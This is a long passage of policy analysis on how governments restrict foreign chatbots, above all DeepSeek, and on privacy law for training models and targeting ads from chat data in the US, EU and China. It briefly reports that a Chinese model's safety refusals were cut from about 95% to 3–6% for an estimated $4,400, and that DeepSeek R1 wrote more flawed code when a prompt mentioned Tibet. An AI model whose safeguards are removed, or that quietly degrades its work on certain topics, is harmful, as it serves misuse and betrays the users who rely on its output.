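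But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law against any other company would require "a distinct inquiry". A chatbot with far fewer American users than TikTok would present a smaller danger. The 2024 law names ByteDance, so it covers ByteDance's chatbots, but it would cover DeepSeek only if the president designated DeepSeek a significant threat. That procedure applies to apps with more than a million monthly users that let people generate, share and view content. A chatbot that mainly gives private replies may not fit this description, although many chatbots let users share conversations.

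The motive for a ban would matter too. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, but the Court upheld the law on the data argument alone and did not decide whether the manipulation argument was acceptable. A ban based on where a chatbot stores transcripts would be easier to defend than one based on its answers about Taiwan.

### Objections and replies

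A state can buy or steal much of this information elsewhere. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data about American military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. Those files include details of debts and directly identify many people with security clearances, so searching a million chats to find such people looks roundabout.

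The files are now more than a decade old, though, and a transcript can show what someone owes this month. Each new source also makes the others more useful because an agency can check one against another. The objection is stronger against banning a single app than against protecting the data. *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025) argues that many companies besides TikTok abuse Americans' data and that targeting TikTok alone will do little for privacy. Kazemi likewise argues that weak privacy law leaves the threat in place. Gorsuch, who voted to uphold the law, conceded that a determined adversary might simply replace one surveillance app with another.

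There is also no public case of a state using chatbot transcripts to blackmail or recruit anyone. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a House committee accused DeepSeek of covertly passing user data to China's ruling party, which goes further than the public evidence. The findings described earlier do not show that officials read anyone's chats. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, was more careful in an interview with The Cipher Brief. She based her concern on Chinese security law and said she was not asserting that DeepSeek shared all its data with the government.

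Intelligence services rarely disclose their successes, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no state has used chatbot conversations this way. But without public cases, nobody outside those services can estimate how often it happens or whether the harm justifies a ban. Governments can reasonably keep their own officials off an app because of what a foreign state could do with the data, since officials can easily switch to another chatbot. Banning the app for everyone needs better evidence because it takes a service away from millions of people.

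Critics, including Chinese officials, suspect that security is an excuse for protecting American companies from cheaper competitors. A ban on DeepSeek would help its American rivals whatever the motive. But a measure can serve both purposes, so it is more useful to examine what it covers than why it was proposed. A rule that applies to every provider under the same kind of foreign legal power, and allows people to run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own machines, is consistent with a concern about data, but banning the local copies too would need another justification.

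The hardest objection for Americans to answer is that a European government could make the same case against ChatGPT, given the American disclosure laws described earlier. Proton, a Swiss company that sells privacy software, replies that Western companies can fight such demands in court. That difference matters, and an alliance with the United States also makes hostile use of the data less likely. But both points concern how the American government is likely to behave, and the Supreme Court did not require proof of how China had behaved before upholding the law against TikTok. If a foreign government's ability and legal power to obtain data are enough to justify excluding an app, Europeans have grounds to exclude American chatbots too.

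## Government bans and data-transfer limits on foreign chatbots

Most governments have not banned foreign chatbots from their markets. They have started by restricting use among their own staff and suppliers, because an employer or a customer can refuse a product without proving that it has done harm. A few regulators have gone further and tried to remove DeepSeek's app from the app stores, and other laws limit the personal data that companies may send abroad. The nurse in the earlier example chats on her own phone in her own time, so of these measures, only removal from the app stores is likely to affect her use.

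### Official devices

In January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek for work or personal purposes, citing security and ethical concerns. Few other bans cover personal use. A governor, for example, can direct state agencies but not residents.

Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes three state bans that followed within two weeks. Texas issued the first, and Governor Greg Abbott called DeepSeek "data-harvesting AI" and said that employees who handle critical infrastructure, intellectual property or personal information needed protection from Chinese espionage. New York's ban covers state-managed devices and networks, and Governor Kathy Hochul cited both surveillance and censorship. Virginia's executive order extends to agencies' contract workers. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced similar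 bills that month.

Taiwan and Australia ordered DeepSeek off government systems in early February 2025, and South Korea restricted it on government computers the same month over concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026).

On 9 July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's apps, website and API, and the cabinet banned them from the state administration. NÚKIB cited weak protection of users' data and the Chinese state's legal power over the company. Under Czech cybersecurity law, operators of critical systems must include such a warning in their risk assessments and respond to it, but the warning does not forbid anyone else to use the service. It does not cover DeepSeek's open-weight models if an organisation runs them locally,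 with no connection to the company's servers.

Users can easily get around these bans by accident, because blocking the DeepSeek app does not block other software, such as a note-taking app, that buys its answers from DeepSeek. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* has this weakness. It covers the DeepSeek app and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing the covered apps. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. A purchasing order has already gone further than the bill.

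### The federal order against DeepSeek

The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council to decide centrally whether a supplier is a national-security risk. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that people inside or outside government can refer a product to the council. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the council must then assess the risk, consider less intrusive alternatives and notify the company before making a recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes the final decision for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

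DHS issued its order on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it at length. The order requires civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

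The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It also does not apply to the nurse's naval base, because the Navy is part of the Defense Department. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Federal contractors must keep it out of only their government work, so a software company could use DeepSeek to answer its own customers but not on a project for the Treasury. Mayer Brown says contractors must check the government's list of orders at least every three months.

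An agency that wants to keep a product can ask for an exception "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". It must give a compelling reason, such as the effect on an essential task, and propose other ways to reduce the risk. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant the exception. DHS has not explained how it counts the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a vendor that learned of it in October would have had no chance to ask its government customers to apply. Until the products are removed, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and log attempts to move data out.

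Most of DHS's reasons relate to DeepSeek's hosted service. Its servers are in China, Chinese law gives the security services wide access to private companies' systems, and users provide personal information when they open an account. Prompts from officials or their suppliers could therefore give China "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. DHS also cites security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one stated risk, that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, would also apply to a copy running in the United States.

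China objected the day DHS published the order. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said Beijing opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). DeepSeek did not immediately comment. Mao's complaint is weak against the ban on the app, because a government is entitled to decide where its officials' questions go, but it is stronger against the order's wording on third-party products.

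### What "DeepSeek implementations" might include

DHS does not define the phrase, which could be read broadly. It clearly covers a help-desk program that sends officials' questions to DeepSeek's servers. It probably also covers a program that runs DeepSeek's downloaded model on a server in Virginia, since engineers would ordinarily call any working copy of a model an implementation.

The status of models derived from DeepSeek's is less clear. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on the outputs of its own R1 model and released the results. An agency might reasonably regard one of these as a Meta or Alibaba model with extra training, or as a DeepSeek product. On the broadest reading, "developed using" would even cover ordinary software whose programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with the code. No agency could check for that, so officials will probably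 rely on vendors' assurances.

Vendors themselves may not know whether their products contain Chinese AI. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a model's country-of-origin label can hide what the model was built from. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

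### Chinese models on American servers

An open-weight model can run without contacting the company that made it. If the nurse's health app ran DeepSeek's model on its own server in Ohio, DeepSeek would never receive her question about her knee, and a Chinese intelligence officer could not get it by ordering the company to hand over its data. The worry about access to data therefore does not justify banning open-weight models that run on American servers.

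There are some exceptions, but each has a narrower remedy than a ban. A host may quietly forward requests to the developer, as Novita did with some MiniMax traffic, so customers need proof of where the model runs. Files that come with a model can include program code, which a careful company inspects or refuses to run. A model that controls a browser or an email account could also send data out, either by design or because someone manipulated it. Blocking the server's outgoing connections prevents most of this but makes such a model less useful.

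The American politicians most worried about Chinese models largely accept that users' data are much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the models on American soil. Two congressional committees reached that conclusion, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which they published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. None of the report's five main findings concerns users' conversations reaching China. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry focused on the models' origin, data and training, on possible distillation, and on how companies acquire the models.

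Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the committees' study of three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on running each. The committees do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law, and Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer.

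If the objection is not about data, it has to rest on something else, and the committees offer several arguments.

The best of them concerns what the models produce, because that does not depend on where they run. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the effect might be an accidental result of political training. Either way, it is a good reason to test a model before letting it write software for a power station, but a weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using a Chinese model to summarise complaints.

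A second argument concerns dependence on Chinese models. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions.

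DoorDash's evidence makes the comparison with telecom equipment seem weak. The company told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model requires no work on masts, and a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer does. The chairmen reply that equipment is easier to find, because a model can be altered, renamed and built into other products. They also point out that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate terms. In October 2026 Beijing proposed limits on exporting some advanced models, so a company that counts on free upgrades may not get them.

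The committees also warn about hacking. They report that safeguards on the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, normally made it refuse about 95% of harmful requests, but that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. That is alarming, but banning American companies from using the model would not stop criminals from downloading it.

Other arguments concern the developers' conduct. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying capabilities from American models through large-scale distillation. Chinese military purchasing records also include a July tender for a cyber training centre that had to integrate DeepSeek. A purchasing ban might be a fair penalty for distillation, though Alibaba would lose no income from Airbnb, which pays it nothing. The military records also confirm the technical point about data, since one project called for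 four Chinese developers' models to run on a network cut off from the internet.

The committees recommend keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, with a narrow waiver, and out of high-risk work in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models that can compete on price. These proposals are far milder than a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, which would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics thought the bill could make downloading DeepSeek's model a crime. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the American approach as a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. As of mid-October, the government had not added any open-weight developer to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over the distillation allegations.

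### Making companies name their models

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended that companies disclose any Chinese AI technology in the products and services they sell in the United States, according to webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns*. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a similar plan that the Trump administration has discussed, under which companies such as Airbnb would have to post the information on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support.

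For users worried about their messages, a label naming the company that runs the model and the country where its servers are would be more useful than one naming the model. An Airbnb guest who saw "Qwen" might assume that Alibaba could read her complaint, although Airbnb keeps it on American servers. An app that used an American open-weight model through a careless foreign host would need no notice if disclosure depended on the model's origin. The House chairmen's "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help buyers trace a model's origins, but they would learn about the handling of their data only if it also included the host.

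### Taking an app out of the stores

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them to train its models. DeepSeek's companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante used its emergency powers under the GDPR to order them to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. The order was addressed to DeepSeek and did not make it illegal for Italians to visit the website.

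In March 2023 the Garante had taken much the same action against an American company, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks and returned after OpenAI explained its practices more clearly and gave users new ways to object to the use of their data. The two cases differ mainly in how the companies responded.

South Korea reached a settlement of this kind with DeepSeek. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 at the request of the country's privacy regulator. Existing users could keep using the app, though the regulator advised them not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate Volcano Engine. The regulator also told DeepSeek to establish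 a lawful basis for sending data abroad and to appoint a representative in South Korea.

These terms corrected what DeepSeek told its users and what it shared with one other company, but they did not move the servers. South Koreans who downloaded the app in May were as exposed to a Chinese legal order as those who had used it in January, so the settlement makes sense as a privacy measure but does little for national security.

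In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When DeepSeek did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. App stores must examine such a notice promptly and decide what to do, but the notice alone does not oblige them to remove anything. This approach gives a regulator some influence over a company with no office in Europe, but leaves the decision to two American firms.

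The GDPR lets a company transfer personal data outside the EU if the European Commission has approved the other country's protections or if the company supplies equivalent safeguards of its own. The Commission has not approved China's protections, and although contract clauses can serve as safeguards, they do not bind the Chinese security services. However, European Data Protection Board guidance does not count data that a person sends directly to a company abroad as a transfer. A regulator therefore has a stronger case when it objects to what the company does with the data next, and Kamp's complaint included DeepSeek's use of contractors in China. Either way, the other GDPR rules apply to a foreign company that offers its service to people in the EU.

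Transfer rules can be expensive for companies with European offices. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data were adequately protected there. TikTok appealed. The same reasoning would apply to chat transcripts stored in Dublin if staff in China could access them.

### Two American laws on data sent abroad

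The United States has no general rule like the GDPR's, but it has two newer laws aimed at foreign adversaries. Both sound as if they should stop a Chinese company from collecting Americans' chats.

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, 28 CFR Part 202, in force since April 2025, restricts what Americans and American companies may knowingly do with China, Russia and several other countries, or with companies and people closely tied to them. It protects six kinds of data, including health data, financial data, precise location and certain personal identifiers. For most purposes the rule applies only to "bulk" data, which for health or financial information means data about more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months. Removing the names does not exempt the data.

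The rule bans data brokerage with these countries. It defines brokerage as selling data, licensing access to data or making a similar commercial deal, but only when the recipient "did not collect or process the data directly from the individuals". DeepSeek collects the nurse's questions directly from the nurse, so it does not receive them through data brokerage.

The rule also restricts vendor agreements, in which one party provides a service to another for payment or something else of value. The count towards 10,000 people includes only dealings between the same American and the same foreign company, so a million users each sending their own symptoms do not make a bulk transfer. The nurse supplies little data about anyone but herself, so she would not reach the threshold even if exchanging her data for DeepSeek's service counted as a vendor agreement.

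Precise location data from certain listed government sites are an exception, because the rule covers them in any quantity. If the nurse's base were on the list and she shared her location with the app, the rule might apply on a very literal reading, though it was hardly written to punish her. Even then, she would be the one in breach, and only if she knew what she was doing.

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from giving Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies these countries control. The ban applies no matter how few people the data cover, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Sensitive data include health information and private messages, but Congress was thinking of messages between people, so a court might have to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot counts. The Act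 defines a data broker as a company that supplies data it "did not collect directly" from the people concerned, so the definition excludes a chatbot app that gathers text from its own users.

The two laws do catch some other ways in which a transcript might reach China.

| Case | Justice Department rule | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse types her questions into a Chinese company's own app. | Does not apply, location data aside | Does not apply |
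| An American health app sends 20,000 users' questions to a model that a Chinese company runs in China. | Allowed only with strict security measures | Does not apply, because the app collected the questions itself |
| An American chatbot company sells 20,000 users' health chats to a Chinese company. | Banned | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| An American data broker sells the Chinese company the same number of health chats, which it bought from the maker of a browser extension. | Banned | Banned, and would be even for one identifiable person |

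The second case is probably the most common, since small apps look for cheap models. The required security measures must keep the Chinese company from seeing data that it could both read and link to a person. A model needs the text of a question to answer it, so the app would have to remove identifying details first, and earlier experiments suggest that this is hard to do well. Running the same model on an American server would be simpler, and the rule allows this because nobody in China would then have access to the questions.

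In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce some of that data in its answers. The subsidiary breaks the rule if it knowingly sells access to people in China. The department thus treats a trained model as something that may contain transcripts, which fits the research on memorisation, but the example does not cover the app that collected the conversations.

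To stop direct collection, a government needs power over the service itself. The US Commerce Department has this power over technology from foreign adversaries, and used it in 2024 to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. A similar order could cover DeepSeek's app and API, but it would face an obstacle that Congress did not face with the TikTok law. The emergency-powers statute behind the Commerce programme does not allow the president to regulate personal communications or the exchange of information such as films and publications. Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, and DeepSeek's lawyers would surely argue that one of them covers chats.

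### China's and Europe's limits on American chatbots

China excludes American chatbots much more completely than the United States excludes Chinese ones. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. People there reach the models through resellers, who hold accounts abroad and forward users' questions.

Chinese regulators have moved against this trade. Early in 2023 they reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT. The generative AI measures that took effect that August require public services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Local regulators have since ordered small companies that had not met these requirements to stop offering ChatGPT through their websites. The same requirements apply to anyone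 reselling Claude to the public. If a foreign company's own service breaks the measures, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

China's stated reasons overlap only partly with American ones. The measures require answers to reflect "core socialist values", so Beijing worries at least as much about chatbots' answers as about the data users give them. China also has strict rules on exporting data. A company that sends sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people abroad in a year needs a government security assessment. That threshold is close to the American one for health data. Unlike the American rule, Chinese law also covers data that foreign companies collect directly from users, because it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in China. Mao accuses Washington of stretching national security too far, but her own government does not let its citizens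 use the American products at all.

European governments have restricted American assistants less, and have mostly limited only their own use of them. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff. Its technical department said it could not guarantee the security of text that these tools send to outside servers. The decision did not single out a country, although the companies behind such features are mostly American.

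Other European bodies are buying local products. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French company Mistral in December 2025 to use its models on infrastructure under French control. The location of the infrastructure matters as much as the model's nationality, because an American warrant could still reach a Mistral assistant on an American company's cloud service but would not reach an American open-weight model on the ministry's own machines.

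## Privacy rules on training and advertising uses

In Europe, a provider may often train a model on people's conversations without asking them, but it generally needs their consent to target ads using a profile built from those conversations. Meta's practices reflect this difference. According to Fortune (2025), it announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its models on Europeans' public posts and conversations with Meta AI unless they opted out. When it began using such conversations to target ads that December, it excluded the EU. American law restricts both uses less, and China has a new consent rule that covers only some chatbots.

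### Consent and legitimate interest

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, and chatbot providers mostly rely on two of them, consent and legitimate interest, for training and advertising. Consent is a free, specific and informed choice that a person makes by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Legitimate interest requires no permission, but the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the person's interests do not outweigh that aim.

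Suppose the nurse worked at a German naval base in Kiel. Improving a chatbot is a lawful aim, but the provider may not need her conversation to do it, since paid experts and synthetic examples can serve much of the same purpose. The final step depends on how sensitive her messages are, whether she would expect this use, and what safeguards the provider offers.

The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training if the company passes a three-step test. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a consumer group's request to stop Meta's training plan. But that case concerned posts anyone could read, and people expect more privacy when they tell a chatbot about their debts.

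### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

The EU's Court of Justice made this rule stricter in a 2023 case about Meta. If a company collects a set of data and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. On that reading, because the nurse mentioned her knee pain, the ban would also cover what she wrote about the loan and the shoes.

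The people who donated chats to Zaman and Hoque mentioned their health in about 21% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 20 conversations has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such mention. Providers filter out sensitive details before training, but no filter catches everything, so it is doubtful whether any large collection of chats fully complies with Article 9 unless users have given explicit consent.

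### Objecting before training and erasing afterwards

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Large chatbot providers usually let people opt out without giving a reason, and the Board lists this among the safeguards that help a company pass the balancing test. It also suggests leaving some time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object before training starts.

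The nurse could also ask the provider to erase her data. The provider would have to delete her stored transcript unless an exception applied, but it is less clear whether it would have to change a model already trained on it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so an erasure request could not apply to the model. Five months later, the Board said this depends on the model, and that it regards a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant.

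A model is unlikely to reproduce one conversation about a sore knee, so the nurse would probably get her transcript deleted without any change to the model. In the Board's view, regulators can go further and order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. This threat gives companies a reason to settle the legal questions before an expensive training run.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

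In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. Member states' negotiators in the Council were divided over it. A draft of 21 May 2026 deleted the clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but the Council restored it in the position it agreed on 21 October.

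None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and must then negotiate with the Council. Its political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). His group, noyb, believes the new Article 88bis would automatically rank an AI company's interests above the user's. Cornelißen (2026), however, concludes in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest.

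If Cornelißen is right, the article mostly confirms what providers already do. European data protection authorities similarly considered the Commission's version unnecessary. According to Inside Privacy, they asked lawmakers to include the three-step test in the article if they kept it. Doing so would remove most of the ambiguity that worries noyb.

Noyb's stronger argument is that the article would cover text people wrote years ago, including old chats. A company with a large archive would gain more from this than one founded last year, even though chats lose much of their training value as they age.

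The Council would also relax the rule on sensitive data by allowing such data to remain in a training set if they got there incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A provider could argue that it wanted examples of good replies and that the information about the nurse's knee was incidental. A court might reject that argument if the product invites health questions, because the provider knows that many people ask them.

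Another new article would let a third party treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as non-personal if it could not identify the people behind the codes. That could make it easier to sell transcripts with the names removed. But a text can still reveal who wrote it, so a buyer would need good evidence that it could not identify anyone.

### Advertising in the European Union

The Court of Justice decided in the same 2023 case that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise ads without its users' consent. Later that year, on the Board's instructions, the Irish regulator banned Meta from relying on either that ground or its contract with users for behavioural advertising throughout the European Economic Area. In 2024 the Court added that a social network may not use all the data it holds about a person for targeted ads without limiting the data's age and type. A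 chatbot provider that wanted to use years of conversations to choose ads would face the same objection.

Sensitive data require explicit consent, and the Court defines them broadly. It ruled in 2024 that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies reveals something about the customer's health, even if the medicine requires no prescription. By the same reasoning, a request for shoes that suit a sore knee could be health data, even if a shop would classify it as a footwear request.

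The Digital Services Act goes further and forbids online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for ad targeting, even if they consent. Platforms also may not show profile-based ads to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and distributes it to the public. Facebook clearly fits this definition, but a chatbot that answers each person privately may not, in which case the nurse would have to rely on the GDPR.

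A separate rule in the ePrivacy Directive covers identifiers stored on a phone or computer, such as advertising cookies. A company needs consent to store or read them unless they are necessary for a service the user has requested. It applies even when an ad is based only on the user's current question, because advertisers often use identifiers to find out whether the ad led to a sale.

The Council wants to let companies measure contextual ads without consent, provided they use no profiling and no data from other sites. Under this exemption, OpenAI could probably count views and clicks in Europe, but it could not use cookies to match those clicks with purchases on advertisers' websites. The Council dropped the Commission's plan to let people refuse tracking once in their browser, but would require websites to let people refuse in one click and to wait four months before asking again. Member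 states would have 24 months to put the rules into national law.

OpenAI's current European ads don't use past chats, so they avoid the hardest questions about profiling. The GDPR still applies to them, because the software must process a question about health to keep ads away from it. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear how regulators would treat ads in chatbots.

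### Why Meta left out three markets

MLex reported that Meta's December 2025 change "initially" excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. aggregoctt's *Meta won't allow users to opt out of targeted ads*, a reposted press report, links the exclusion to strict data laws in those places. Meta hoped to extend the change to every market soon, according to its announcement, quoted by TipRanks.

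Meta's recent legal troubles make this likely. In the EU it would need users' consent, but its plan had neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. In March 2025 it settled a British case by agreeing to stop using the personal data of Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, for targeted ads. She had relied on the right to object to direct marketing, which has no exceptions and can be used without giving a reason. In November 2024, South Korea's regulator fined Meta 21.6 billion won, about $15 million, after finding that it had collected information about users' religion, politics and same-sex relationships and made it available to advertisers without valid consent.

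The exclusion apparently still held in June 2026, when NuTech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026) listed the same three markets as exceptions. The guide comes from a marketing agency's blog, so it is weak evidence of what Meta does.

Meta may already have a way to ask Europeans for permission to use their chatbot conversations for ads. After the European Commission found it in breach of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, Meta promised EU users a choice between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data. It planned to introduce the choice in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under DMA* (2025). Meta could try to include conversations in the fully personalised option, but a general agreement to personalised ads would probably not be explicit enough to cover what users tell a chatbot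 about their health.

### The FTC and the letter from 36 groups

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator of chatbot data in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

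On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and children's groups asked the FTC to suspend Meta's plan and investigate it. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), they argued that the plan was deceptive because people expect their conversations with an assistant not to be used for advertising unless a company clearly tells them otherwise. They also argued that it was unfair because it exposes intimate information without giving people a real choice.

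The charge of deception is the weaker one. Meta (2025) promised to start notifying people by email and in its apps on 7 October, ten weeks before the change. The groups replied that the email contained only a brief update, but a notice can be brief without being misleading. Their case is stronger for chats that people wrote before the announcement, when Meta's published explanations mentioned training but not advertising. The FTC warned companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of old data could be unfair or deceptive.

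To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial harm. The letter mentions discrimination, damage to reputation and a loss of free expression, but documents no case in which an ad based on a chat caused any of them. Meta could also argue that people can avoid the harm by not using its assistant.

The groups' most practical argument relied on a 2020 order that settled an earlier FTC case against Meta. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or changed practice, record its safeguards and give the FTC its quarterly reviews on request. The FTC can seek fines for breaches of an order, which it usually cannot do for a first violation of Section 5. But the order does not require Meta to obtain approval before going ahead. The letter therefore asked the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed the assessment, and to finish a 2023 proposal that would ban Meta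 from making money from minors' data.

Despite the letter, Instagram changed its privacy policy on 16 December as announced, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). The new policy also removed details about which information Instagram uses to choose ads. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalise its chatbot's replies, according to *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026). Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data.

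### State laws and children's data

About twenty American states have general privacy laws. Most let people refuse targeted advertising, but they usually define it as advertising based on someone's activity on other companies' sites. This right generally does not apply when OpenAI uses the nurse's ChatGPT history to choose the ads she sees in ChatGPT, because that data comes from its own service. Many of these laws do require consent to use sensitive data, which could include her health information.

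Maryland's law, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, is stricter. A company may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product the person requested, even if the person consents to other uses. A provider must process the nurse's question about her knee to answer it, but would have trouble arguing that using the question to train next year's model or choose an ad is also strictly necessary.

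Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This could help researchers and journalists more than the nurse, who would have to read the notice and, if she objected to the practice, find another chatbot.

The rule that applies most directly to ads in conversations is Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. It bars providers from using what someone writes to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. It also restricts the sale and sharing of users' messages. The law does not cover general assistants, though people discuss their mental health with those too.

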